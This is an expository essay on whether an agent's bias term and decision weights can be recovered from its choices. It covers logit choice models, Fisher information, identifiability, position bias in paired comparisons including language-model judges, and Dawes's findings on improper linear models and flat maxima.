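# Identifying an agent's biases and weights from its behaviour

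## What does it mean to recover an agent's parameters from its choices?

Psychology, economics and machine learning all face the problem of inferring the parameters behind an agent's behaviour. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a tenant looking for a flat, a committee or a computer program. An observer who sees only the choices starts by writing down a decision model, which is a rule with adjustable numbers (the parameters) that gives the probability of each choice in each situation. The observer then searches for the numbers that fit the recorded choices. The two kinds of parameter that matter most here are bias terms and aggregation weights. A bias term is a constant that favours one option whatever the options contain. The aggregation weights, or weights for short, set how much each input counts in the overall evaluation. Recovery can succeed for one of these and fail for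 the other, even within the same model fitted to the same choices.

### A model of a single choice

Suppose an agent looks at pairs of flats and picks one from each pair. Option A is always the flat at the top of the page and option B the one below it. The flats differ in two attributes, closeness to work and rent. The probability that the agent picks A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w1·x1 + w2·x2)/T))

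Here x1 is A's advantage in closeness, in units of ten minutes, and x2 is A's advantage in rent, in hundreds of euros. Disadvantages are negative. The weights w1 and w2 convert these advantages into a common score. The bias term b adds a constant to the score, which here represents a lean towards the option at the top of the page. T is the choice noise, or temperature, and the larger it is, the closer the agent comes to choosing at random. The formula uses the exponential function, exp, to convert any score into a probability between 0 and 1. The observer sees x1, x2 and the choice, and has to infer the rest.

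Suppose an agent has b = 0.4, w1 = 1, w2 = 0.5 and T = 1. Flat A is ten minutes closer (x1 = 1) and 200 euros more expensive (x2 = −2). The two attributes cancel, since 1 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0, so the score equals the bias and P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 0.60. Without its bias towards the flat at the top of the page, the agent would choose each flat half the time. The same agent would pick A 55 per cent of the time with T = 2 and 98 per cent of the time with T = 0.1.

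Psychologists widely use this rule under the name softmax. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses an "inverse temperature" β, equal to 1/T. Rearranging the formula shows that the logarithm of the odds, ln(P(A)/(1 − P(A))), equals (b + w1·x1 + w2·x2)/T, so the parameters add up like the terms of an ordinary straight-line equation.

### Likelihood and identifiability

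The likelihood of a parameter setting is the probability that the model, with that setting, assigns to the choices the agent made. Suppose the agent meets the pair of flats above five times and picks A three times. If the observer already knows the weights, the likelihood of b = 0.4 is 0.60³ × 0.40², or 0.035. The likelihood is 0.031 for b = 0 and 0.028 for b = 1, so five choices barely distinguish no lean from a strong one. With 500 choices in the same proportion, the likelihood of b = 0.4 would be more than 20,000 times that of b = 0.

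More data reduces the uncertainty that comes from finite samples, but some uncertainty can remain even with infinitely many observations. The economist Tjalling Koopmans separated these two problems in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949) and called the second identification. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) surveys more than two dozen uses of the word in econometrics and asks, roughly, whether someone who knew the whole population behind the data would then know the parameter.

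If the agent chooses between that one pair of flats for ever, the observer learns P(A) exactly, and therefore that b + w1 − 2·w2 = 0.4. A different agent, with no bias, w1 = 1.4 and w2 = 0.5, would also choose A 60 per cent of the time. Two such settings are observationally equivalent, which means that they give the same choice probabilities in every situation the observer can see. *Hypothesis Testing over Observable Regimes in Singular Models* (2026) concludes more generally that statistical methods can distinguish between classes of equivalent settings, but never between settings in the same class.

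A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited, error-free data would determine a single value for it. For choices, error-free data means the exact probability of each choice in each situation. In the running example, T must be fixed first, because doubling b, both weights and T together would leave every probability unchanged. Three kinds of pair are then enough to identify b and the weights. When the two flats have the same attributes, the log-odds of choosing A equal b, which is 0.4. When A differs only in being ten minutes closer, the log-odds are 1.4, and subtracting b gives w1 = 1.0. When A differs only in being 100 euros cheaper, they are 0.9, so w2 = 0.5.

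So the same model is unidentifiable with one set of situations and identifiable with another. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026), written for users of differential-equation models, says it is a common mistake to apply a textbook example's identifiability result to a study with different measurements. It also warns against mistaking a lack of structural identifiability for a software fault.

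Whether parameters can be recovered can also depend on their true values. Dufresne, Harrington and Raman (2018), in *The Geometry of Sloppiness*, work through a case in which someone picks one of two biased coins and an observer sees only how many of four tosses came up heads. Usually the observer can work out everything except which coin is which. If the coins have the same bias, however, the observer cannot recover the probability of picking the first one at all.

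Practical identifiability is more demanding because it requires the available data to narrow the parameter to a usefully small range. The bias term is practically identifiable in the 500-choice example but not in the five-choice one. How small the range must be depends on what the observer wants to do with the estimate. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats structural identifiability as a minimum requirement and uses the phrase "acceptable precision" for practical identifiability.

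Fisher information measures how sharply the probability of the data changes as a parameter changes. In large samples, its inverse approximates the variance of the estimate. In the running example, with T = 1 and the weights known, each choice contributes P(A) × (1 − P(A)) to the information about b. A hundred choices at P(A) = 0.60 contribute a total of 24, which gives a standard error of about 0.2. If the flats are so unequal that the agent takes A 99 per cent of the time, a hundred choices contribute only about 1, and the standard error is about 1.

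With several parameters, the information becomes a matrix. In *Identification in Parametric Models*, Rothenberg (1971) showed that, under weak regularity conditions, an observer can distinguish a parameter setting from nearby ones exactly when this matrix has an inverse. The matrix has no inverse for the agent with a single pair of flats. But as Preston and colleagues explain, a combination of parameters can be precise even when the individual parameters are not. The matrix still shows which combination the data determine, in this case b + w1 − 2·w2.

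Fisher information is calculated at one point in parameter space, so with little data it can miss a second region that fits almost as well. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, say it has "severe shortcomings" and recommend the profile likelihood instead. To compute the profile likelihood for the bias term b, the observer fixes b at some value, re-fits all the other parameters, records the best likelihood, and repeats this for other values of b. Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2012), in *Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology*, take a flat curve to mean that the parameter is structurally unidentifiable. They take a curve that falls from its peak and then levels off on one or both sides to suggest that the parameter is practically unidentifiable, and one that drops quickly towards zero on both sides to mean that the data determine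 the parameter.

### One best estimate, or many that fit equally well

Fitting software normally returns one number per parameter, the maximum likelihood estimate, whether or not the data support it. Wilson and Collins describe an extreme case in which only two of three parameters affect the likelihood. The optimiser will usually find the best values for those two and return a random value for the third, and the output looks the same for all three. For the agent with one pair of flats, every setting with b + w1 − 2·w2 = 0.4 is a best fit. An observer who reports b = 0.4 has picked one point from an infinite plane, when the defensible result is the whole plane. Econometricians call a parameter point identified when the model and data leave a single value, and set identified when they leave a range.

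Bayesian methods can hide the same gap. They start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes the parameters before the data come in. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the product gives the posterior. Where the likelihood is flat, the posterior has the same shape as the prior, so a narrow prior gives a narrow posterior. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives an example in *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014), in which the prior for an unknown probability is a hump centred on one half and the data have no bearing on that probability. The posterior is then the same hump, which is a proper distribution but contains no information from the data. Gelman suggests measuring how far the posterior has moved from the prior.

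*From simulation to model fitting*, a chapter of an online course in cognitive modelling, fits a model to a simulated agent that makes 120 choices between right and left. The agent's log-odds of choosing right equal a bias plus a weight times the log-odds of another player's past right-hand choices. The true bias is 0 and the true weight is 1. From prior to posterior, the standard deviation of the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.213, but that of the bias falls only from 0.3 to 0.292. The chapter concludes that the model has estimated both, which overstates what the choices revealed about the bias. Nearly all the precision of that estimate came from the prior, and the estimate itself moved from 0 to 0.235, away from the true value.

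This is probably because the other player chose right about 80 per cent of the time throughout. The input to the weight therefore varied little, and a bias to the right had almost the same effect as a stronger weight. Some of the weight's precision probably comes from the prior on the bias. When the same chapter fits only a bias to 120 choices, with a much looser prior (standard deviation 1), the posterior standard deviation falls to 0.234.

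A prior can also pull the estimate towards the wrong values. Raue and colleagues fitted a model of a hormone binding to its receptor and confined each parameter to the range from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ to make the Bayesian computation possible. One practically unidentifiable parameter had its best fit near 10^−1.8, yet most of the posterior samples lay above 1, on a long plateau where the fit was worse but which covered a much wider range of values. After further measurements, the samples gathered near the original best fit. A prior based on real outside knowledge does add information, but the observer should credit that information to its source and not to the agent's choices.

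### Testing recovery on simulated choices

Before collecting any real choices, an observer can run a parameter recovery test to find out whether a planned experiment will determine a parameter. The observer simulates choices from known parameter values, fits the model to those choices, and compares the estimates with the known values.

1. Fix the design: how many pairs of flats, and with what differences in closeness and rent. It should match the real study.
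2. Pick true values, say b = 0.4, w1 = 1 and w2 = 0.5, with T held at 1.
3. For each pair compute P(A) and let a random number decide the choice.
4. Set the true values aside and fit the model to the simulated choices with the same code that will later fit the real ones.
5. Repeat with many other true values, covering the range that real agents are likely to occupy.
6. Plot estimates against true values, one parameter at a time, and then the estimates of different parameters against each other.

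The last plot, which is easy to leave out, shows whether b and w1 are trading off. They are if their estimates are correlated even though their true values were unrelated across simulations. Wilson and Collins warn that such a correlation in real data may not reflect anything about the agents. The range in step 5 also matters. In their demonstration, a simulated learner chose 1,000 times between two slot machines that paid out 20 and 80 per cent of the time, and they repeated this 1,000 times with new values of β and of a learning rate. The estimates matched the true values fairly well overall, and best when β was between 1 and 10. Outside that range, the estimates of both β and the learning rate were less accurate. Very large values of β are hard to tell apart because they all produce nearly the same choices.

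A recovery test assesses each parameter separately. *A tutorial on fitting joint models of M/EEG and behavior*, which covers models that combine brain recordings with choices, notes that some of a model's parameters may recover and merit analysis in real data while others do not. Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a best-case scenario because the simulated agent follows the fitted model by construction, and a real agent almost certainly does not.

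### Three meanings of "bias"

The literature uses one word for three things that this subject has to keep apart. The bias term is a parameter of the agent, the b of the running example. Wilson and Collins have one in their simplest model, a participant who ignores the task and presses one of two buttons with probability b. (Their b is a probability, so 0.5 means no lean; in the running example no lean is b = 0.)

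A systematic error, which psychologists often call a cognitive bias, is a regular departure from rational choice, such as overvaluing the present. It need not appear in b. A tenant who gives this month's rent too much importance compared with next year's has a distorted weight, but may not favour either position on the page. A non-zero b is not always an error either, since the agency might put its better flats at the top of the page.

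Estimation bias is the average gap between a statistical method's estimates and the true value. If the recovery test above returned an average estimate of 0.5 for agents whose bias term is 0.4, the estimation bias would be 0.1. This is a property of the method rather than the agent, so a method with estimation bias can report a bias in an agent that has none.

### The claim

None of these definitions settles which parameters an observer will recover. In one of Koopmans's examples, demand for a good depends on its price, this year's income and last year's income, while supply depends only on price. No amount of data is then enough to recover the constant in the demand equation, but the ratio of the two income coefficients, which gives their relative importance, can be recovered. Similarly, the bias of the simulated agent choosing between right and left remained more uncertain than its weight.

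For some decision models and some sets of observed situations, an observer can recover an agent's bias term closely from its choices, even when those choices determine the weights poorly or not at all.

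## Why can a bias be easier to estimate than a set of weights?

A bias term affects every choice an agent makes, but a weight matters only when the two flats differ in its attribute. When several attributes differ together, the observer also has to work out which of them influenced the choice. The Fisher information of the running model measures the resulting loss of precision.

Suppose T is known to be 1 and the agent picks each flat about half the time in every pair. Suppose also that x1 and x2 both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a typical pair differs by about ten minutes and 100 euros. Let r be the correlation between x1 and x2. It is 0 if flats closer to work cost the same on average as others, and it approaches 1 if the closer flat is almost always cheaper by a proportionate amount. In most cities closer flats cost more, which makes r negative, but the arithmetic is easier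 to follow with a positive r, as in a town where flats near the offices are cheaper because the offices are beside a motorway.

### The calculation

As before, each choice contributes P(A) × (1 − P(A)) to the information about b. To get its contribution to any other entry of the information matrix, multiply that quantity by the two numbers that stand next to the two parameters in the score. These are 1 for b, x1 for w1 and x2 for w2. With choices near 50:50, P(A) × (1 − P(A)) is about 1/4. Over n choices, x1² and x2² each add up to about n, x1·x2 adds up to about nr, and x1 and x2 themselves add up to about 0. The matrix is therefore n/4 times the following:

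| | b | w1 | w2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| w1 | 0 | 1 | r |
| w2 | 0 | r | 1 |

The zeros mean that uncertainty about the weights does not spill over into the estimate of the bias. Inverting the matrix gives a variance of 4/n for the bias and 4/(n(1 − r²)) for each weight. The standard errors are the square roots, 2/√n and 2/√(n(1 − r²)). With 400 choices they come to:

| r | b | Each weight | w1 + w2 | w1 − w2 |
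|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 1.41 |

At r = 0, the bias is no easier to estimate than a weight. At r = 0.9, each weight is more than twice as uncertain as the bias, and at r = 0.99 it is seven times as uncertain. The observer would need about 2,100 choices at r = 0.9 and about 20,000 at r = 0.99 to reduce a weight's error to 0.10.

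Pairs in which one flat is closer and the other cheaper best separate the weights, because the agent has to give up one advantage for the other. If x1 and x2 follow a normal distribution, half of all pairs are like this at r = 0, but only 14 per cent at r = 0.9 and 4.5 per cent at r = 0.99. In the remaining pairs, one flat is both closer and cheaper, and an agent who picks it may care about the commute, the rent or both.

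The last two columns of the table show that, at r = 0.9, the choices determine the sum of the weights more precisely than their difference. The running agent has w1 = 1 and w2 = 0.5. The observer can estimate the sum, 1.5, with an error of 0.10, and so knows how strongly the agent responds when a flat improves on both attributes at once. The difference is 0.5 with an error of 0.45, so the observer cannot confidently say that closeness counts for more than rent. This is one reason quite different weights can predict nearly the same choices.

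Preston and colleagues describe such cases using the eigenvectors of the information matrix, the directions in parameter space along which the data are most and least informative. For the two weights, these directions are the sum and the difference, with information proportional to 1 + r and 1 − r. Systems biologists call well-determined combinations "stiff" and poorly determined ones "sloppy". If r is negative, as it would be in most cities, the difference is stiff and the sum is sloppy, but the error in each weight is the same as before.

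The factor 1/(1 − r²) also appears in ordinary linear regression. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of estimation methods, uses it to explain what happens when two inputs grow exponentially. Their logarithms are perfectly correlated, so the regression yields only the ratio of the two coefficients, not their individual values.

A diagonal entry of the information matrix gives the precision of a parameter only if the observer already knows all the others, so an observer who looks only at the diagonal will miss the problem. *Fair Multi-party Machine Learning* (2019) proposes the sum of the diagonal as a score for a set of data, on the grounds that large entries correspond to less uncertainty about a parameter. But in the running model every diagonal entry is n/4 whatever the value of r, even though the error of a weight rises from 0.10 to 0.71.

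### Swapping the order of the options

The zeros in the first row of the matrix depend on x1 and x2 averaging 0. An observer can guarantee this by showing every pair of flats in both orders. Swapping the flats reverses the sign of each difference but doesn't change the agent's lean towards the top of the page.

Two flats differ only in that one is ten minutes closer to work. The agent in the running example picks the top flat 80 per cent of the time when it is the closer one and 35 per cent when it is the farther one. The log-odds are 1.4 and −0.6. Their average, 0.4, is the bias b, and half their difference, 1.0, is the effect of the ten minutes. The average equals b however the flats differ, so the observer can find the bias without knowing the weights or even which attributes the agent considers.

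*JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a paper on seven replications of political science studies, says that asking about each pair of options in both orders identifies the position effect, and that a single-order design cannot. This is true when the observer has no measurements of the options' contents, because an uneven split between the two positions could then mean that one position had better options. In the running model, a single order is enough to separate the position effect from the quality of the options, but only because the observer measures x1 and x2 and trusts the formula that combines them.

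Randomising the order has the same effect on average. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, ask a language model which of two items is stronger on each of several features, and fit a single position term shared by all the features. They report that random order makes the items' scores "essentially insensitive" to this simplification. The separation is imperfect if the agent has a lean. In the example with the two flats, P(A) × (1 − P(A)) is 0.16 in one order and 0.23 in the other, so the two orders do not quite cancel in the information matrix.

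When there are many items to compare, a bias can also be much easier to estimate than an item's score, because the bias is present in every trial. Suppose an observer compares each of 200 items once with every other, in random order, and estimates a score for each item. All 19,900 comparisons carry information about the position term, but each item appears in only 199 of them. With choices near 50:50, the standard error is about 0.014 for the position term and 0.14 for an item's score. A theorem by Arnaudo and colleagues, for designs that compare every pair at least once, puts the same upper limit on both kinds of error, which is consistent with a gap of this size. A weight is similarly harder to estimate when its attribute rarely differs between the options. If only one pair of flats in ten differs in having a balcony, only the choices between those pairs help to estimate the weight on balconies.

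Balancing the order in which options are presented does not make it safe to leave the bias out of the model. Statisticians have been adding an order parameter to models of paired comparison since at least Davidson and Beaver (1977), and *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) describes their version. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows what goes wrong without one when a language model judges which of two responses is better. Its choices depend on the difference in quality, multiplied by a sensitivity that acts as a weight, and on a bias towards one position.

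Suppose the judge picks the first of two equally good responses 90 per cent of the time. P(A) × (1 − P(A)) is then 0.09 instead of 0.25, so a small improvement in quality shifts its choices only 36 per cent as much as it would shift an unbiased judge's. Averaging over the two orders cancels the bias, but the averaged choices are still less sensitive to quality. A model with no bias term therefore estimates the judge's sensitivity at about 36 per cent of its true value. In general, the factor is about 1 − D², where D is the probability of picking the first of two equally good responses minus the probability of picking the second. For the agent in the running example, D is 0.2, so the estimate is only about 4 per cent too low.

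The approximation assumes that most pairs are close in quality. It still fitted well when Liu and colleagues tested it on real, held-out judgments. Across 15 language-model judges, the logarithms of the predicted and observed factors had a correlation of 0.99. Uneven presentation order also distorts the estimated sensitivity. In one of their calculations, the true sensitivity and the position effect are both 1, and the better response comes first in 40 per cent of comparisons. The fitted sensitivity is 0.528 without a position term and 1 with it. An observer who ignores an easily estimated bias can therefore get the weight wrong, however many choices they observe.

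### More inputs and one-sided choices

With more than two inputs, the standard error of a weight depends on how its input relates to all the others together, so the correlation between any two inputs is not enough to determine it. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (Zhao, Sur and Candès, 2020) shows that the standard error is inversely proportional to the input's standard deviation when all the other inputs are held fixed. For two inputs of variance 1, that standard deviation is √(1 − r²), which gives the formula above.

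Suppose each listing also carries a score from the agency that roughly averages closeness and rent. Closeness and rent are uncorrelated, and each has a correlation of 0.7 with the score. Together they predict almost all of the variation in the score, although no single correlation is high enough to cause concern. With 400 choices, the standard error is therefore 0.71 for the weight on the score and about 0.50 for each of the other two weights. The standard error of the bias is still 0.10, because all three inputs average 0.

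Weights are hard to estimate even from independent inputs if there are many inputs relative to the number of choices. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 binary outcomes with 800 independent inputs. On their scale, the formula for choices near 50:50 gives a standard error of 2 for each weight. The usual large-sample theory, which allows for the many outcomes whose probabilities were far from 50:50, gives 2.66. The actual spread of the estimates over 10,000 simulations was about 4.75. A test that should have wrongly flagged an irrelevant input 5 per cent of the time did so 10.8 per cent of the time.

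The estimated weights were also too large, by a factor of about 1.5. This is an estimation bias in the sense of the previous section. It inflates all the weights by the same factor, so on average it preserves their relative sizes. The simulated model had no bias term, so the experiment does not show how accurately a bias would have been estimated alongside 800 weights.

The factor of 1/4 in the derivation is a best case, because P(A) × (1 − P(A)) is largest when P(A) is one half. For the agent in the running example, at r = 0.9, some pairs are lopsided enough to bring the average down to about 0.18. With 400 choices, the errors are then about 0.12 for the bias and 0.28 for each weight. If every choice were as one-sided as in the 99 per cent case of the previous section, the errors would be five times as large as at 50:50, or 0.50 for the bias and 1.15 for each weight. The bias estimate would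 still be more precise than the weight estimates, but with an error of 0.50 we couldn't reliably tell a bias of 0.4 from zero.

At the extreme, the agent's choices follow a rule without exception. If a straight line through the plot of x1 against x2 separates every pair where the agent picked A from every pair where it picked B, no maximum likelihood estimate exists, as Zhao and colleagues explain. Scaling up b and the weights together always improves the fit, so no finite values fit best. The observer can still learn something about their ratios, because only some lines separate the two groups, but not about their size.

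### When the advantage disappears

The bias is easier to estimate than the weights when the observer has fixed T, the bias is the same in every pair, the attribute differences average about 0, and the attributes either move together or vary little. If the differences average 0, have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, the bias and the weights are equally easy to estimate. Other designs make the weights easier to estimate than the bias.

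Suppose the agency puts its better flats at the top of the page, so that both differences average 2 instead of 0, with r still at 0.9. The variance of the bias becomes (4/n)(1 + 2m²/(1 + r)), where m is the average of each difference. With 400 choices and m = 2, the bias's standard error rises from 0.10 to about 0.23, the same as that of each weight. The observer now sees hardly any pairs of nearly identical flats, which show the bias most directly. The observer can estimate the score of an average pair, b + 2·w1 + 2·w2, with a standard error of 0.10, but has to extrapolate from there to a pair with no differences to get the bias. If the attributes are uncorrelated, the standard error is 0.30 for the bias and only 0.10 for each weight.

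These figures are still based on choices near 50:50. In this design, choices are that even only if the weights nearly cancel or a bias towards the lower flat offsets its disadvantages. The agent in the running example meets neither condition, so it would pick the top flat of an average pair 97 per cent of the time, and all its parameters would be harder to estimate.

If the observer shows the same flats in random order, the error of the bias returns to 0.10, again with choices near 50:50. The errors of the weights hardly change, going from 0.23 to 0.22 at r = 0.9. The bias is therefore easier to estimate because of the design, not because of the nature of biases. Subtracting the averages from x1 and x2 before fitting does not achieve the same thing as changing the order. The fitted constant will have a small error, but it will be the score of an average pair, not the agent's lean between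 equal flats.

A wide spread of attribute differences makes the weights easier to estimate relative to the bias. *Scalable regression calibration approaches to correcting measurement error* (2023) states that, in models of this kind with a single input, a larger input variance gives a more precise coefficient for the same number of observations. If flats typically differ by twenty minutes and 200 euros, and the two differences are uncorrelated, the error of each weight falls to 0.05 while that of the bias stays at 0.10. The gain is smaller in practice, since bigger differences also make the choices more one-sided.

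Comparing the errors of a bias and a weight only makes sense once the units are fixed. Measuring closeness in single minutes rather than tens of minutes would divide both w1 and its error by ten without making the estimate any more certain. Comparing each error with the size of its parameter can help. In the uncorrelated case, an error of 0.10 is 25 per cent of the running agent's bias, 20 per cent of w2 and 10 per cent of w1. By that measure, the bias is the least well estimated of the three.

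A narrow spread has the opposite effect. In psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical stimuli, researchers often estimate a person's threshold, the level of a stimulus at which performance reaches a set standard. *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* (Serrano-Pedraza, Vancleef and colleagues, 2020) notes that researchers often assume a value for the slope, the counterpart of a weight, because estimating it as well takes many more trials. This is probably partly because the usual procedures adjust the stimulus after each answer, which concentrates the trials near the threshold, where the input varies little. The threshold is not a pure bias term, since it depends on the slope as well as the constant, and a wrong assumption about the slope can bias the threshold estimate.

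When an agent has only one input, balanced between left and right, there is no second weight to confuse with the first. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents that judged which of two patterns had the higher contrast in 300 trials. One parameter shifted the perceived contrast to one side, and another set the perceptual noise, which acts as the inverse of a weight. Both parameters could be recovered when the agent always pressed the button it intended, although very high noise levels were slightly harder to estimate. Neither could be recovered when the agent pressed buttons at random.

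The case that a bias is easier to estimate is also weaker when the bias changes from one situation to the next. *JEV versus LLMs* reports a position effect in one study that was almost absent in another, and a single b fitted to both would not describe either study accurately. If the top flat always has a balcony and the bottom one never does, the bias and the weight on balconies enter every score as the same sum. The observer then cannot separate them, however many choices it sees, even if it can estimate the weights on closeness and rent precisely.

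## Why do different weights often predict the same choices?

In the town where flats near the offices are cheaper, an observer can estimate the sum of the agent's two weights well but their difference badly, because the difference has so little effect on what the agent chooses. Weights far from the true ones can therefore predict almost every choice correctly. Psychologists call this a flat maximum. If we plot the accuracy of the predictions against the weights, the curve peaks at the best weights but is nearly level on either side.

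### Two agents who mostly agree

Suppose one agent weights closeness and rent at 0.5 each, and another weights them at 0.8 and 0.2. Neither has a bias, and for now both always take the flat with the better score. The attribute differences x1 and x2 again each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is r.

The agents' scores for a pair of flats are 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 and 0.8·x1 + 0.2·x2. The covariance of the two scores is 0.5(1 + r), and their variances are 0.5(1 + r) and 0.68 + 0.32r. Their correlation is therefore

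ρ = √(0.5(1 + r) / (0.68 + 0.32r))

The agents make the same choice when their scores have the same sign. If x1 and x2 follow a normal distribution, this happens with probability 1 − arccos(ρ)/π.

| Correlation of the attributes (r) | Correlation of the scores (ρ) | Pairs with the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.36 | 62% |
| −0.5 | 0.69 | 74% |
| 0 | 0.86 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 89% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 96% |

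The first agent cares equally about closeness and rent, while the second cares four times as much about closeness as about rent. At r = 0.9, they still disagree about only one pair in 23.

Some errors in the weights change the score much more than others. Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2) produces a mean squared change of 0.18(1 − r), which is 0.018 at r = 0.9. Raising both weights by 0.3 produces 0.18(1 + r), which is 0.342 at the same r, or 19 times as much.

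Choice noise makes the two agents even harder to tell apart. If the agent with weights 0.8 and 0.2 chooses with T = 1, an observer who knows those weights can predict about 67 per cent of its choices at r = 0.9. An observer who believes the weights are equal does only about 0.2 of a percentage point worse.

### Random weights and expert judges

The best-known evidence comes from research on expert judgment. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) summarises five comparisons that Dawes and Corrigan published in 1974. Each compared the accuracy of people who predicted an outcome from several scores with the accuracy of weighted sums of the same scores.

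In the first study, 29 clinical psychologists used 11 personality-test scores to judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. In the second and third, 80 students at Illinois and 41 at Oregon, respectively, used 10 measures to predict the first-year grades of 90 graduate students. The fourth compared an Oregon admissions committee's ratings of students with the ratings that faculty later gave them, and its weighted sums used three measures. In the fifth, experimenters assigned values to ellipses based on their size, eccentricity and greyness, and participants estimated those values.

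Dawes and Corrigan standardised the inputs and gave each weight the correct sign but a random size. They did this 10,000 times for each task. The table gives average correlations with the true outcome.

| Task | Judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
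| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

The "model of the judges", which uses weights that the researchers recovered from the judges' own predictions, was more accurate than the judges in all five tasks. Dawes had argued in 1971 that this was because judges follow valid principles inconsistently, and the recovered weights keep the principles while removing the inconsistency. But random weights beat the recovered ones in three of the five tasks and came close in the other two, so the accuracy of the recovered weights was no evidence that the judges' weights were especially good. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), he withdrew his 1971 explanation with the words "I was wrong", although he was reluctant to give it up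 entirely.

These correlations are with outcomes, so they do not directly test how well different weights predict the judges' own decisions. Dawes thought the lesson applied to those decisions too. He wrote in 1972 that linear models are "lousy models of human judgment" because the data fit them too easily. In the ellipse task, for example, the experimenters computed each value by multiplying the three dimensions together in pairs and adding the products. This rule is not a weighted sum of the dimensions, yet an equally weighted sum correlated with the values at 0.97.

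### How much do the wrong weights cost?

Dawes credits the term "flat maximum" to von Winterfeldt and Edwards. The maximum is flat because the loss depends on the square of the error in the weight. *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) starts with one standardised input whose best weight is 0.9. Using 0.8 or 1.0 instead lowers the explained variance by 0.1², or one percentage point. With several inputs, the loss is the sum of the squared errors plus twice the sum of r·e·e′ over every pair of inputs, where e and e′ are the errors in the pair's weights and r is the correlation between the inputs. Errors in opposite directions on positively correlated inputs partly cancel, as they did for the two agents.

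Wainer then proves an "equal weights theorem" for k uncorrelated inputs whose true weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. Wainer calculates that giving every input a weight of 0.5 loses less than k/96 of the variance on average. However, the proof mistakenly omits a division by the width of the interval. The correct average loss is k/48, which is still only a thirteenth of the variance that the true weights explain.

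Rozeboom (1979) objected that Wainer's assumptions can hold for at most three inputs. Uncorrelated inputs cannot explain more than 100% of the variance, so their squared weights cannot add up to more than 1. In Wainer's range the squared weights average about 0.27, so four of them would add up to more than 1 on average. The theorem is stated for any number of inputs but therefore covers far fewer cases, though the squared-error formula behind it is sound.

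Waller (2008) points out in *Fungible weights in multiple regression* that with three or more attributes, every set of weights other than the best one belongs to an infinite class of sets that give exactly the same squared error. Waller calls the members of such a class fungible, meaning interchangeable. With only two attributes, just two sets of weights lose a given small amount of fit, one on each side of the best weights.

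Suppose the agent also considers the size of the flat, that every pair of the three attributes correlates at 0.9, and that the true weights are one third each. An observer who instead gives closeness a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.25 gets scores that correlate at 0.998 with the true ones, and predicts 98 per cent of noiseless choices. Giving the 0.5 to rent or size instead works equally well. The squared correlation falls by 0.004, slightly less than the drop of 0.005 used as an example in UCLA OARC's statistical software guide *How can I generate fungible regression weights*. An observer who accepts any model that fits this well could therefore name any of the three attributes as the most important.

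Waller and Jones, in *Locating the extrema of fungible regression weights*, give methods for finding the weights that point furthest from the best-fitting ones for a chosen loss of fit. An observer can use these methods to see how far the weights could move. Unlike a confidence interval, this range does not shrink as the sample grows. But with enough choices, the observer can detect even a loss of 0.004 and reject the weights that cause it.

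### When the weights do matter

Both Dawes and Wainer attach conditions to their results. The observer has to know whether each input raises or lowers the prediction, and the inputs should not be negatively correlated once they are all scored so that higher values raise it. Wainer also advises dropping inputs with very small weights.

The second condition fails when attributes conflict, as closeness and low rent do in most cities. At r = −0.9, the two agents agree on only 62 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Conflict is also common wherever someone has already removed the plainly inferior options. Dawes describes how the Denver police chose a new bullet in the 1970s. Policymakers could not agree on the weights for stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders, so the researchers Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally and found a bullet that was better than the existing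 one in all three respects. For all but eight of the available bullets, there was another that was better on both stopping power and harm, so any sensible weighting would have led to one of those eight. But the weights mattered in choosing among the eight, because more stopping power meant more harm.

Equal weights also predict poorly when some attributes matter far more than others. If an agent cares about only one of ten uncorrelated attributes, equal weights predict 60 per cent of its noiseless choices. Equal weights can still predict well with the wrong sign on one attribute if the attributes are strongly correlated. For example, an agent that gives closeness a weight of 0.8 and cheapness a weight of −0.2 prefers the more expensive of two equally close flats. If closeness and cheapness have a correlation of 0.9, equal weights predict 88 per cent of its choices.

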